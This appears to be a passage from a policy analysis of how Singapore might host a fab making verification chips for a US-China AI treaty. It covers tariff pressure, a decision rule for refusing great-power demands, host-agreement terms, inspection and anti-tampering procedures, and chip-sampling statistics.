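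Singapore's ministers have other arguments against American punishment. The United States had a trade surplus with Singapore of over US$33 billion in 2025. Singapore is the third-largest Asian investor in the United States, and trade and investment between the two countries support about 350,000 American jobs. The United States has still imposed tariffs on Singapore's goods.

### Tariffs in late 2026

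The US Supreme Court ruled the 10 per cent tariff of April 2025 unlawful, and a new 12.5 per cent tariff on Singapore took effect on 24 July 2026. It was part of a round of duties on 60 trading partners, which Washington justified by concerns about forced labour (The Business Times, *US imposes new tariffs on 60 partners over forced labour concerns*, 2026). About a third of Singapore's domestic exports to the United States (goods made in Singapore, not just shipped through it) face the new rate (The Star, *Trump imposes new 12.5% tariff on Singapore*, 2026).

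On 25 November the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed raising the tariff rate from 12.5 per cent to as much as 20 per cent, this time claiming that Singapore and 13 other trading partners have too much manufacturing capacity. The rate could fall to 10 per cent if Singapore signs an "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade". USTR will hold a hearing on 25 January 2027, and the new rate could take effect soon afterwards.

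*Over $9 billion of S'pore goods affected by US tariffs* (Subhani and Lim, 2026) reports that the proposed US tariffs would affect about S$9.4 billion of exports a year and raise the average American tariff on Singapore's goods from 7.8 to 10.3 per cent. An extra 7.5 percentage points on the affected exports would come to about S$700 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of Singapore's GDP, and American importers would bear some of it. Analysts quoted in CNA's *New US tariffs* (2026) also expect a limited near-term effect, though they warn that the barriers may last.

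Since January 2026 the United States has charged a separate 25 per cent tariff on a narrow band of advanced logic chips, exempting chips bound for American data centres (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The tariff order also reserves the power to tax semiconductors generally, the machines that make them and the products that contain them. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said a "targeted" policy was on the way, under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*).

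A simple treaty chip falls outside the present tariff. Even if a wider tariff applied, 25 per cent of the American half of a US$37 million order would be under US$5 million. The foundry would care much more about the tariff on its other chips. GlobalFoundries has plants in the United States and would probably avoid the tariff. UMC has no fab of its own there, so Washington could offer it tariff relief in return for dropping the treaty work.

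In its complaint, USTR also objects to Singapore's financial support for semiconductor companies and its failure to discourage Chinese investment. If Singapore subsidised a chip line for a treaty with China, American trade officials could add that line to their list of objections.

### A rule for refusing

Suppose a powerful government demands that Singapore break the treaty. If Singapore refuses, there is some chance p that the government punishes it, at a cost S. If Singapore complies, there is some chance q that others find out. It then suffers a loss L, made up of its reputation, the benefits of the treaty and the other power's goodwill. Singapore should refuse when

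p × S < q × L

If p = 0.5, S = 10 and L = 8, with S and L in any unit of harm, the expected harm from refusing is 5. If others would very probably discover that Singapore had complied, say with q = 0.9, the expected harm from complying is 7.2, so Singapore refuses. If discovery is unlikely, with q = 0.2, the expected harm from complying is only 1.6, so Singapore complies. The two expected harms are equal at q = 0.625.

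These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same government might resist a public demand and quietly accept a private one. The answer can also change easily. At q = 0.9, Singapore stops refusing once S rises above 14.4, so a threat 50% larger would be enough to make it accept.

An assessor can use the tariff dispute to put dollar figures into the rule. Suppose Washington made the 10 per cent rate conditional on Singapore holding back treaty chips. The difference between 10 and 20 per cent on S$9.4 billion is S$940 million a year, about twenty times the value of the initial chip order. With p at 0.5, the expected cost of refusing is S$470 million a year, or about 0.06 per cent of GDP. Since the demand is public, q is close to 1, and Singapore should refuse if giving in would cost it more than that. A loss that large is quite plausible for a country whose economy depends on foreign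 companies' trust.

But Washington could threaten much more than a tariff. The chip industry contributes nearly 6 per cent of Singapore's GDP, or about S$48 billion a year, and depends on American machines. Even a 5 per cent chance of losing half of that for a year has an expected cost of S$1.2 billion. So the result depends heavily on which threat Singapore's ministers believe.

Singapore is already facing a milder version of this choice. A ban on importing goods made with forced labour might persuade Washington to lower the 12.5 per cent tariff, which costs about S$1.2 billion a year in duty. MTI told parliament that such a ban would be expensive for businesses and could affect trade with other partners. *NDR 2026* (Oh, 2026) reports that in August Wong called it unrealistic to trace every shipment through Singapore to satisfy American demands. By early December Singapore had not adopted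 a ban and was still paying the tariff. This is modest evidence that it will pay a substantial sum rather than meet an American demand, though it has not ruled out the ban and may be bargaining.

### What the rule leaves out

The p in the rule should be the extra chance of punishment that comes from refusing. If Washington would raise tariffs anyway, Singapore gains nothing by obeying. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the target also believes that obedience will spare it. Wong doubts that obedience would spare Singapore from tariffs. "The reasons keep changing but the tariff wall keeps getting higher," he said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Singapore PM rejects US grounds for tariff increase to 20%* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American chip policy inconsistent and mercurial.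 Unpredictable punishment is frightening, but it gives a country less reason to obey because obeying may not prevent it.

Alliance politics is harder to express as a single S. Singapore's ministers want American forces to stay in the region, and they might give in to protect that relationship even if Washington made no threat. Washington could also offer a reward, such as easier access to AI processors. The rule has no term for rewards, but an assessor could add the reward's value to p × S, since Singapore would lose the reward by refusing.

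Domestic opinion matters too, but probably less than in many democracies. James Fearon argued in "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997) that leaders can make a commitment believable by stating it publicly, because voters punish them for backing down. Singapore's governing party has held power since 1959, so its leaders face less risk of being punished this way. But they can plan further ahead than leaders who expect to lose office in a few years, and they may care more about damage that arrives slowly.

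Refusing can become the better choice if demands are repeated. In the example with q = 0.2, Singapore's loss is 1.6 if it gives in once and 5 if it refuses. But if giving in encourages three more demands of the same kind, and Singapore gives in to those too, its total loss is 6.4. This assumes that one refusal would end the demands, but a stubborn great power might continue making them.

The rule also assumes that a government can only refuse or comply. In practice, it can ask for clarification, delay paperwork or refer the matter to a committee, and Singapore is good at finding responses that are hard to object to, as it did over Huawei. With treaty chips, however, a long enough delay would have the same effect as complying.

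### Five scenarios

The values in the table are guesses, on the same scale as the example. They assume that Washington threatens harm worth 10 and Beijing harm worth 6, and that each would carry out its threat half the time, which gives expected losses of 5 and 3. They also assume that if Singapore openly breached the treaty, it would lose 5 in reputation and benefits, plus the goodwill of whichever power it had wronged, worth 3 for China and 5 for the United States.

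| Scenario | Cost of refusing (p × S) | Cost of complying (q × L) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open US demand to halt shipments to China | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 1 × 8 = 8 | Refuse |
| Secret US request to alter chips | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 | Too close to call |
| Chinese pressure to delay deliveries | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Refuse |
| Opposite demands from both | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Stop everything |
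| War over Taiwan | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 1 × 8 = 8 | Comply |

In one scenario, Washington accuses China of cheating and publicly asks Singapore to stop sending China treaty chips. Singapore decides whether its customs officers clear the shipments. Because the demand is public, Singapore can't comply discreetly, and the rule favours refusing the demand unless the threat is worth more than 16.

Even if Singapore resisted American pressure, the chips might not reach China. Many of them need an American licence because of their destination, and UMC would probably hold those back whatever Singapore said. BIS could also cut off the plant's supply of spare parts. Washington would need Singapore's help mainly to stop finished chips that require no licence, and it might prefer not to ask at all, because a quiet letter to an equipment supplier would be easier than a public quarrel with a friendly government.

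**A secret American request.** An American intelligence agency asks its Singaporean counterpart to let it alter some chips bound for China. Washington could not openly punish a refusal without revealing its request, so p is lower, although it could always find a pretext. If the alteration were discovered, Singapore would be worse off than after an open stoppage, because it would have deceived a treaty partner. The table therefore doubles L, and the two costs are still almost equal.

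Singapore has more reason to refuse to alter chips because they stay in data centres for years, where inspectors can keep examining them. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the change in any one year, they have a 67 per cent chance of finding it within five years. The expected loss from complying then rises from 3.2 to nearly 11.

Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, Australian newspapers reported in 2013 that Singapore's intelligence service had helped Western agencies tap an undersea cable. Malaysia summoned Singapore's envoy to explain, but the two countries' relations did not suffer much. If the report was accurate, Singapore has secretly cooperated with Western agencies before and faced few consequences when exposed. A treaty partner would presumably react more strongly than Malaysia did, since the treaty would exist to prevent such deception.

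In this scenario Singapore controls only whether its own officials help. The agency could go straight to someone inside the plant, and may prefer to, because every official who hears about the plan could leak it.

**Chinese pressure to delay deliveries.** China wants to slow monitoring in its own data centres. It could hold the chips at its own customs, but then inspectors would know whom to blame, so it asks Singapore to find problems with the paperwork. A delay of a few weeks might pass as ordinary bureaucracy, so q is only 0.6.

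China has often used trade to punish other governments. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system, the number of Chinese visitors fell by nearly half in 2017, and the retailer Lotte had to close most of its shops in China. Singapore received about 3 million visitors from mainland China in 2024, more than from any other country. Losing half of them would hurt hotels and shops but would not seriously damage the whole economy. Singapore would also risk American anger if it helped China escape monitoring.

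This scenario depends more than the other four on Singapore's own decision. China controls few of the plant's supplies, and the parties could stockpile the tungsten. China could threaten UMC's Chinese fabs, and UMC might then slow production and blame a faulty machine. But once the chips were finished, Singapore could send them on time.

**Opposite demands.** The United States tells Singapore to withhold the chips bound for China, and China tells it to withhold those bound for the United States. Keeping to the treaty therefore offends both powers, with an expected loss of 8. If China only insisted on receiving its own chips, Singapore could satisfy it by keeping to the treaty.

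If Singapore obeyed only Washington, it would lose 5 in reputation and treaty benefits and face an expected Chinese punishment of 3, again a total of 8. If it obeyed only Beijing, it would lose 10. Singapore would lose least by stopping all shipments and calling it a technical pause. Each power would get what it asked for, so Singapore would lose only the 5 for breaking the treaty. Pressure from rival powers therefore doesn't always help a small host stay firm, because when both powers want to escape the treaty, their pressure encourages the host to let them.

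Dependence on foreign suppliers makes the pause even more likely. An American order could stop the machines, and Chinese threats to UMC's fabs could discourage the company from looking for a way around it. Singapore's main decision would then be what to do with chips already in storage.

If China attacked Taiwan, UMC and VSMC could lose contact with their head offices, and the US would probably tighten export controls on anything bound for China within days. The plant might stop production in a few weeks without Singapore deciding anything.

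Singapore would still have to choose whether to release its finished chips, whether to exempt them from any sanctions of its own, and how far to let American forces use its bases. Both powers would care far more about the bases than about the chips. We can infer little from the rule about such a war, except that Singapore would not risk its safety for the chips.

### The case that a small state can be credible

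Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in "The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance" (1981) that a company will keep promises no court can enforce if the extra money customers will pay for reliability is worth more than it could gain by cheating once. Singapore fits this description unusually well. Foreign companies accept its high rents and wages partly because it is reliable, and openly breaking a treaty would put the income they bring at risk.

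Both powers also use Singapore for services that would be inconvenient to replace. The US Navy repairs and resupplies ships there. Chinese companies base regional head offices and raise money there, and a Chinese state bank has cleared renminbi payments in the city since 2013. Robert Keohane's "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971) described how small countries got what they wanted from Washington through the American agencies that needed them. The Pentagon might likewise argue against punishing Singapore over a chip shipment, and some of the 6,600 American companies there certainly would.

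Small states have resisted pressure in much more dangerous situations. Annette Baker Fox's *The Power of Small States* (1959) covers the diplomacy of five small states during the Second World War. Turkey, Sweden and Spain stayed out of the war partly by persuading each side that more pressure would do it more harm than good, and by pointing to the other side's likely reaction. But Sweden did give in to some demands, such as letting German troops cross its territory by rail.

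Singapore also has less to fear from punitive tariffs because it can afford to support its exporters. Peter Katzenstein argued in *Small States in World Markets* (1985) that small European countries accept shocks from abroad because they compensate the people who lose from them. Singapore does something similar with a grant for companies hit by tariffs. In 2026 the government raised its share of the costs from up to 50 per cent to up to 70 per cent, according to MTI's *Oral reply to PQs on Updated Assessment on Impact on Singapore's Economy*.

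Singapore's ministers have lately sounded firm. Wong said on 30 November that Singapore would not give up control of its economic and trade policies for a lower tariff (Subhani, 2026, *US claims of Singapore's excess capacity are 'misguided and wrong'*). The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said much the same the next day (AsiaOne, 2026, *'We will negotiate, but we are not going to compromise national interests'*). Such statements are easy to make, but they would embarrass the government a little if it gave in later.

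### The case that it cannot

Albert Hirschman explained why small countries are vulnerable to large trading partners in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller trading partners. Either country can stop trading, but stopping hurts the smaller one much more. If trade between the United States and Singapore suddenly stopped, most Americans would hardly notice, while Singapore would face a severe recession.

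Control of technology makes the imbalance worse. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) that some states control hubs that everyone else's business has to pass through, and can shut others out. Chipmaking machines are such a hub. The treaty fab alone would not be worth the risk to Singapore, because it would bring in perhaps US$37 million from its first order, while Washington could endanger an industry that earns Singapore about a thousand times as much every year.

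Washington could put pressure on Singapore in small ways and deny that any of it was a punishment. It could make licences slower, delay aircraft parts or leave Singapore out of the next agreement on AI processors. A threat to close Singapore's chip industry over a small number of treaty chips is hard to believe, because Washington would damage itself by carrying it out. American companies own or rely on much of the industry, and carmakers would run short of chips.

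Friendship with the United States may weaken Singapore's resistance further. Daniel Drezner found in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments tend to win larger concessions from friends than from enemies. A friend expects fewer quarrels, so it worries less that a concession now will put it at a disadvantage later. If that holds here, Singapore would give way more readily to the United States than to China, as China would fear.

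Reputation may also be worth less than Singapore's supporters think. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in crises between the 1930s and the 1960s. They paid more attention to an opponent's present power and interests than to whether it had kept its word before. Press studied military threats rather than business promises, but foreign companies may think similarly. A carmaker that saw Singapore give in to enormous American pressure over an AI treaty might keep ordering its chips there. L would then be smaller, and giving in would be easier.

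Singapore's leaders openly acknowledge the country's limits. Asked in July 2025 whether Singapore was helpless, Wong answered that there was "not much we can do to change these large, powerful forces", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM Lawrence Wong's Dialogue at the IPS-SBF Conference*. His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said in November that any tariff deal would involve "give and take" and trade-offs that Singapore must be ready to accept. Singapore could give up a treaty fab in such a deal, particularly if the fab was still only a plan.

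### What would change the estimate

Singapore would probably refuse an open demand backed by tariffs at their present level (perhaps a two-in-three chance). It would probably give in to a credible threat to its whole chip industry or to its air force. How it would respond to a secret request is too uncertain to put a number on. Singapore seems better able to resist Chinese pressure than American pressure, because China has less to take away and little control over the plant.

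The text of any reciprocal trade agreement between Singapore and the United States would be the most useful new evidence. Malaysia's agreement, signed in October 2025, committed it to align with American export controls. If Singapore accepted a similar clause, it might have promised to stop the shipments that the treaty required, and the estimate should fall sharply. If it rejected the clause and accepted a 20 per cent tariff instead, the estimate should rise, because Singapore would have borne a known cost to keep its own policy. A deal that only lowered tariffs would be less informative.

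China's response to a deal would also matter. In April 2025 its commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against countries that made agreements with Washington at China's expense. If China retaliated against Singapore and Singapore then changed the deal, an assessor would have to raise the estimate of China's influence. If China only complained, any threats it made over treaty chips would seem less credible too.

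The conditions that Washington attaches to "trusted access" to AI processors could also change the estimate. A promise to report suspicious buyers would have little effect, but a right for American agents to inspect any Singapore plant that uses American machines would have a much larger one, because Washington could threaten to withdraw access to the processors whenever Singapore kept the agents out of the treaty fab.

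Evidence about secret requests is rarer, and much of it would come from leaks. If a former official or a court case revealed that Singapore had refused a foreign intelligence agency's request and suffered for it, Beijing would have a better reason for confidence than any minister's speech. Proof of another arrangement like the alleged cable tap would give it reason for doubt. Without such evidence, the parties could watch how Singapore negotiates the treaty. They should ask for an explanation if it resists letting inspectors record its own officials' visits to the plant.

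## Writing host terms that rely less on Singapore's resolve

Singapore would probably resist some threats and give in to others, so the treaty parties should write terms under which it rarely has to resist anyone. They need a host agreement between Singapore and the treaty body (the organisation that supervises the plant), and a contract with the foundry. Singapore has some practice with host agreements because it hosts several international bodies, three of which have had both the United States and China as members.

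### Three bodies that have served both powers

In 2006 a group of Asian governments opened a centre in Singapore to share reports of attacks on ships under ReCAAP, a regional anti-piracy agreement. ReCAAP ISC's *About ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre* lists 21 parties, including both powers. The treaty text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships* (2012), gives each party a seat on a council that decides by consensus, and leaves the centre and its host to agree on immunities. The current host agreement lasts five years and ends on 31 March 2027, according to the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Singapore to Host the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy*. An office can move with its computers, so five years is enough for it, but a production line would need at least 15.

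A good host cannot keep a great power in an agreement it no longer wants. The United States joined ReCAAP, which Singapore hosts, in 2014 and contributed about $50,000 a year, according to NDTV's *What the US Exit From a Piracy-Fighting Pact Means for Asia*. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations, and the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists ReCAAP among them. Singapore had apparently done nothing to provoke the order. A party can leave on 180 days' notice, but it is unclear whether Washington has formally given it, since ReCAAP ISC's *35 incidents of Armed Robbery Against Ships in Asia* (2026) still counted 21 parties in July.

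A treaty fab run by the Taiwanese company UMC would raise the question of whether Taiwan is a state. The fab's documents could avoid it by naming UMC as a contractor and leaving out Taiwan's government. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a trade forum, avoids the same question by calling its members "economies". According to globalEDGE, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan all joined APEC in 1991, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei".

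The Permanent Court of Arbitration, based in The Hague, handles disputes between states and between states and companies. Both powers are parties to its 1899 founding convention, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention for the pacific settlement of international disputes*. The court's Singapore office opened in 2018 under a host agreement signed in 2017. The office has since worked on more than a hundred cases and moved to premises more than twice as large, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Expansion of Permanent Court of Arbitration Singapore Office* (2025).

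None of the three bodies has guarded a technology that the two powers were competing over. ReCAAP shares information about piracy, which both powers oppose. The APEC Secretariat manages more than 250 projects, according to APEC, and the Court's office helps with cases that the parties bring to it. Neither power would gain much by corrupting or closing any of them. The organisations that police nuclear and chemical weapons are in Vienna and The Hague, and they mostly inspect plants in other countries. Singapore's record therefore shows that it can give both powers' officials visas, offices and equal treatment. A treaty fab needs all of these, but they are easier to provide than protection for a contested technology.

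### Legal status and immunities

Under Singapore's *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948*, the president can issue an order granting immunities to any organisation that Singapore and at least one foreign government belong to. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with an executive council of only the United States and China. If the treaty body had the same two members, Singapore would not belong to it, so a Singaporean minister would have to add it to the Act's short list, which now includes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

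The Act protects a body's archives and its "premises occupied as offices", a phrase that poorly describes a room full of chipmaking machines. Singapore gave broader protection to INTERPOL's complex there. Under the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ICPO-INTERPOL) Order 2012*, no public officer may enter the premises without the consent of INTERPOL's secretary general or the complex's director. The treaty fab needs the same rule, with an exception for fires. Parliament could pass a short law to remove any doubt that the rule covers a production line.

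An order may not give anyone more immunity than an international agreement requires. Negotiators therefore have to write each protection into the treaty or the host agreement, because Singapore's cabinet cannot simply add a forgotten one later. The president can also withdraw immunities from nationals of a country that denies the same immunities to Singaporeans, according to the official text on Singapore Statutes Online. The host agreement should bar Singapore from using this power against one side's inspectors during a dispute.

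The Act's most useful provision for treaty chips allows an order to exempt goods from Singapore's import and export bans if the organisation itself ships them for its official use. Under such an order, if the treaty body bought the chips at the plant gate and exported them in its own name, a future Singaporean ban on electronics exports, like the one against Russia, would not apply to them. The order should explicitly define official use to include monitoring data centres.

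Immunity in Singapore gives no protection abroad. The Dutch government hosts the International Criminal Court in The Hague but has not been able to prevent American pressure on it. The United States has sanctioned a dozen of the court's staff over cases involving Israeli officials and American personnel. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that Washington is also pressing the court's 125 members to leave and threatening to sanction organizations that work with the court.

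The comparison is imperfect because the United States never joined the court but would have signed the AI treaty. Still, each party should promise not to sanction the treaty body, its staff, the foundry or their suppliers for treaty work, and write that promise into its own law.

### Inspectors, waivers and suspensions

Both powers need inspectors at the plant day and night. From 1988 to 2001, a treaty on nuclear missiles allowed this at far more sensitive factories. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out of its gate, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. These inspectors only had to recognise large missiles, though, while inspectors at a treaty fab would have to watch how the chips were made.

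Singapore should approve a list of inspectors in advance and give them long visas, so that officials don't have to decide whether to admit each one on arrival. It could still expel an individual, provided that a replacement from the list can start the same day. Production would pause if Singapore shut out all of one side's inspectors, but it would continue under camera monitoring if a government recalled its own, because otherwise either side could close the plant by withdrawing its inspectors. American export officers should enter only as treaty inspectors, with a Chinese inspector present.

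The parties should get all the export waivers before they order machines. American regulations let BIS suspend or revoke a licence without notice, so an ordinary licence is a weak guarantee. An act of Congress that required a year's notice before withdrawing a waiver would be stronger. If the notice also protected deliveries of spare parts, a fenced line that processes 2,000 wafers a month could make 24,000 in that year, almost twice the 12,400 needed for 30 million small chips. A later Congress could repeal the act, but it would have to do so in public.

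Either party should be able to freeze a suspect batch of chips for, say, 14 days without giving evidence, after which a joint technical panel would decide what to do with it. All other batches would keep moving. The parties would have to limit these freezes, perhaps to three a year each, because otherwise one of them could freeze every batch in turn.

The agreement should require each shipment to leave on its scheduled date unless Singapore's cabinet signs and publishes an order to stop it. Delay is Singapore's easiest way to give in quietly to pressure, and under this rule officials could not hold back a shipment by delaying. The treaty body should also publish every government request about the plant within a day. Singapore would then have more to lose by complying with a request, because others would be more likely to find out.

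Another term would work even if Singapore gave in to pressure. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off hardware that inspectors cannot check. The parties could extend this rule to new AI processors that lack a treaty chip. A government that blocked chips meant for its own data centres would then have to leave expensive processors idle. The rule needs an exception for shortages caused by the other party, allowing owners to run the affected processors under temporary inspection by people. Otherwise, China could keep American processors switched off by blocking chips bound for the United States.

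### Arbitration and the owner's liability

ReCAAP's parties settle disputes only by negotiation, which would help a government that wanted to delay. The treaty should instead commit both powers to arbitration in advance. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has rooms in Singapore that are free for the cases it administers, according to its *Singapore Office* page. The court also runs fact-finding inquiries, according to its *Host Country Agreements*, and these would suit a dispute over whether somebody altered a chip.

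China may object to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which acted as registry for the 2016 South China Sea case that China boycotted. The parties could still use the Court's rooms and staff but choose the arbitrators themselves. Each side might name two arbitrators, and those four would pick a chair. The panel should be in place before chip production starts, and it would need the power to issue a temporary ruling within days.

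Disputes over money between the foundry and the treaty body can go to ordinary commercial arbitration. In October 2025 Singapore and China signed a declaration on commercial dispute resolution, endorsed by leading arbitration centres in both countries, according to Allen & Gledhill's *Singapore and China sign new Joint Declaration on Cooperation* (2025). This suggests Chinese institutions are comfortable settling business disputes in Singapore, though not necessarily security disputes.

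UMC, the foundry's owner, would take on a large risk for an order worth about $37 million. Seagate paid $300 million for selling to Huawei, and a Chinese court could award damages against UMC for complying with US rules. The contract should therefore make each government pay for the losses its own measures cause. UMC would remain liable for its own negligence, up to a limit, and for deliberate tampering by its managers. It should not be liable if a faulty chip leads one power to accuse the other of cheating, because no company could insure against the consequences.

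A government that has just broken the treaty may refuse to pay, so the parties could deposit $300 million in advance, the same amount as Seagate's penalty. That comes to $10 for each of 30 million chips, and the parties would get the money back if nobody made a claim.

### Protecting a batch from tampering

Protection begins with the design files. Each side uses its own software to check that the final layout matches the published design. Both then compute a hash of the layout file and sign it. Before making masks, the foundry still has to distort the layout's shapes to allow for the way light blurs them, and add dummy pieces of metal to keep each layer flat. An attacker could hide a malicious change among millions of legitimate ones, so the parties must be able to repeat the foundry's changes and compare the results. UMC would probably consider its methods trade secrets and demand strict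 confidentiality.

A mask shop, often a separate company, then writes the pattern for each layer onto a plate. Inspectors from both sides watch the machine load the file and check the file's hash. They then scan the finished mask and compare it with the file. They put the masks in a box with a seal from each side and open it only at the printing machine.

At the plant, wafers travel between machines in closed carriers that hold 25 each. Inspectors seal the carriers and record which machine processed each wafer, when, and with what settings. They count wafers in and out, including broken ones. If a wafer goes missing from the record for an hour, they destroy it, which costs about $3,000.

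After packaging and testing, the parties choose which chips to take apart. They can use hashes to keep either side from controlling the choice. Each side picks a secret number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the sides reveal their numbers, and a public formula uses the sum to select the chips. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number wouldn't match the published hash. The parties must make the selection after the batch is sealed, or a saboteur could swap the selected chips for good ones.

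Laboratories on each side then strip and photograph their chips, which destroys them. The treaty body ships the rest. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer as random a selection of chips as possible, so that an attacker can't steer a bad batch to a particular data centre.

### How many chips to examine

Suppose a fraction f of a batch has been altered. A randomly chosen chip is sound with probability 1 − f, so n chips are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, inspectors need this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

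n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, inspectors must examine 299. The batch size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The table applies the formula to a month's output of 2,000 wafers, or about 4.85 million good chips. Imaging time depends on the number of layers and the detail required. If a chip has ten layers and three need the finest setting from the earlier calculation, one microscope takes about a day to image it.

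| Share altered | Altered chips in a month's output | Chips to examine | Time with ten microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 485,000 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1% | 48,500 | 299 | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 4,850 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 485 | 29,956 | 8 years |

Ten microscopes on each side could therefore keep up with production at the 1 per cent level, but not at much lower levels. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are compromised, they calculate a 63 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. They also suggest imaging only some of the sampled chips to save money. But if inspectors image a tenth of the sample, their chance of imaging a compromised chip falls to about 10 per cent.

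Inspectors can improve on random sampling by also choosing chips according to how a saboteur would work. Factories process whole wafers, so changing a machine setting usually alters every chip on a wafer. One chip from each of the 25 wafers in a carrier would then be enough to include an altered one. A mask prints roughly 30 copies of a small chip at a time, and a saboteur who changed the mask might alter only one of them, so inspectors should also take a chip from each of the 30 positions. They would still need the random sample to catch attacks that nobody anticipated.

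### What imaging can miss

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip under the microscope. If they recognise only half of the altered chips, they must examine 598 chips instead of 299. No sample is large enough to catch a kind of change that they cannot see.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested how well inspection detects changes to a chip's layout. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and the other compared the layouts with microscope images of the finished chips. The second team found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres but missed three at 28. This is a good reason to choose a 40-nanometre process for a simple treaty chip, even in a plant that also offers 22.

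Changes to dopants are harder to see because they don't alter the circuit's shapes. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal the wrong type of dopant if inspectors strip the chip down to its contact layer. The paper estimated that imaging this layer could take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. A slightly wrong dose of the right dopant would be even harder to spot, and could be enough to weaken a random number generator. Electrical tests on the generator might catch it, though a skilled attacker would design the change to pass them.

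Photographs also don't reveal a flaw in the agreed design, because the chip would match that design. They don't show what software somebody loads later, whether a test engineer copied a key, or what happened to the other chips after the sample left. The parties have to rely on the witnesses, the records and the random distribution of chips to protect against an attacker who needs only one altered chip.

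### Making the chips before a crisis

The best protection against a stoppage is to have the chips already. At 2,000 wafers a month, a fenced line could start the 8,250 wafers for 20 million chips in just over four months. Each wafer then takes two or three months to process, so the last would be finished about seven months after the first was started. By the fifth month the line would have completed about 5,000 wafers, or 60 per cent of the order. Packaging and testing would add perhaps a month or two.

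This schedule begins only when the line works, which might be a year or two after the treaty takes effect. If a crisis came before then, the parties would have few chips. They could reduce this risk by ordering some wafers from the foundry's ordinary line at the start, under weaker supervision, and replacing those chips later.

The line could then keep running to build up a stock. Chips for 30 million existing processors and three more years of sales at the 2025 rate would need about 25,800 wafers. The line could start all of these wafers within a 13-month period, for roughly $77 million. Storage is not a problem, because twenty million packaged chips would fit in one or two shipping containers.

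Each party should keep the chips for its own data centres on its own soil, in a store that the other side's inspectors seal and watch. Neither a foreign government nor a customs officer in Singapore could then stop the chips from reaching the servers. A party might still seize its store, but it would gain little if it had to leave its new processors switched off. A smaller reserve in Singapore would cover accidents.

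A second plant in another country would help if Singapore stopped shipments or the plant there burned down. TSMC's joint plant in Dresden, planned for 2027 with 28- and 22-nanometre processes, is one possibility. Moving a design to another company's process requires new layouts and masks and probably takes about a year, so the parties should do this before they need the second plant. They could give it a tenth of the order, about 825 wafers, to keep its staff in practice.

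Nearly any second plant would also use American machines, so Washington could stop both at once. Large stocks are the main safeguard against this. The parties could also prepare Aarne and Petrie's paired design, with one chip from each bloc, and test it while relations are good.

### Flaws found too late

A serious disadvantage of making most of the chips early is that a design flaw found two years later would already be in all 20 million of them. Software updates can fix some flaws but not a weak random number generator or a key that leaks through the power supply. A government that found such a flaw first might keep quiet and use it.

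Replacing the wafers would cost only about $25 million, but replacing the chips in data centres would be much more work. At 15 minutes each, 20 million replacements would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. This is another reason to put treaty chips on separate cards, which a technician can swap quickly.

The host terms should also delay the main order long enough for people to attack the design. A first run of 500 wafers would give about 1.2 million chips, plenty for early installations and testing. Aarne and Petrie want security researchers to receive randomly chosen samples and outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to earn rewards for breaking into the production process. Six months of this would uncover many of the obvious mistakes, but would be less likely to uncover a flaw that an intelligence agency wanted to keep for itself.

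The foundry can also hold some wafers half-finished, with transistors but no metal wiring. If the designers have left spare transistors on the chip, they can correct many logic errors by changing only the wiring masks. This saves weeks of processing, though it can't repair a bad transistor.

On balance, early production is better. A stoppage could come within days and last for years, while the parties could replace a flawed chip in a year or so if the plant still worked. But if they found a flaw during a stoppage, they would have no way to make replacements. The second source and the half-finished wafers are mainly meant for that case.

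### Warning signs

The treaty body should agree in advance what counts as a warning and how it will respond. If it waits until relations are bad, one party will insist that nothing is wrong.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A government renews an export waiver late or for a shorter term | Run the line at full speed, and order a year's spare parts and materials |
| Singapore has not renewed the host agreement two years before it ends | Move the Singapore reserve to the parties' stores and shift orders to the second source |
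| Singapore signs a trade deal that commits it to follow American export controls | Obtain a written exemption for treaty chips before starting the next batch |
| One side's inspectors wait more than a week for entry | Pause production, and set aside any wafers made without them |
| An official visits the plant without appearing in the public record | Freeze the batches made that week and image extra chips from them |
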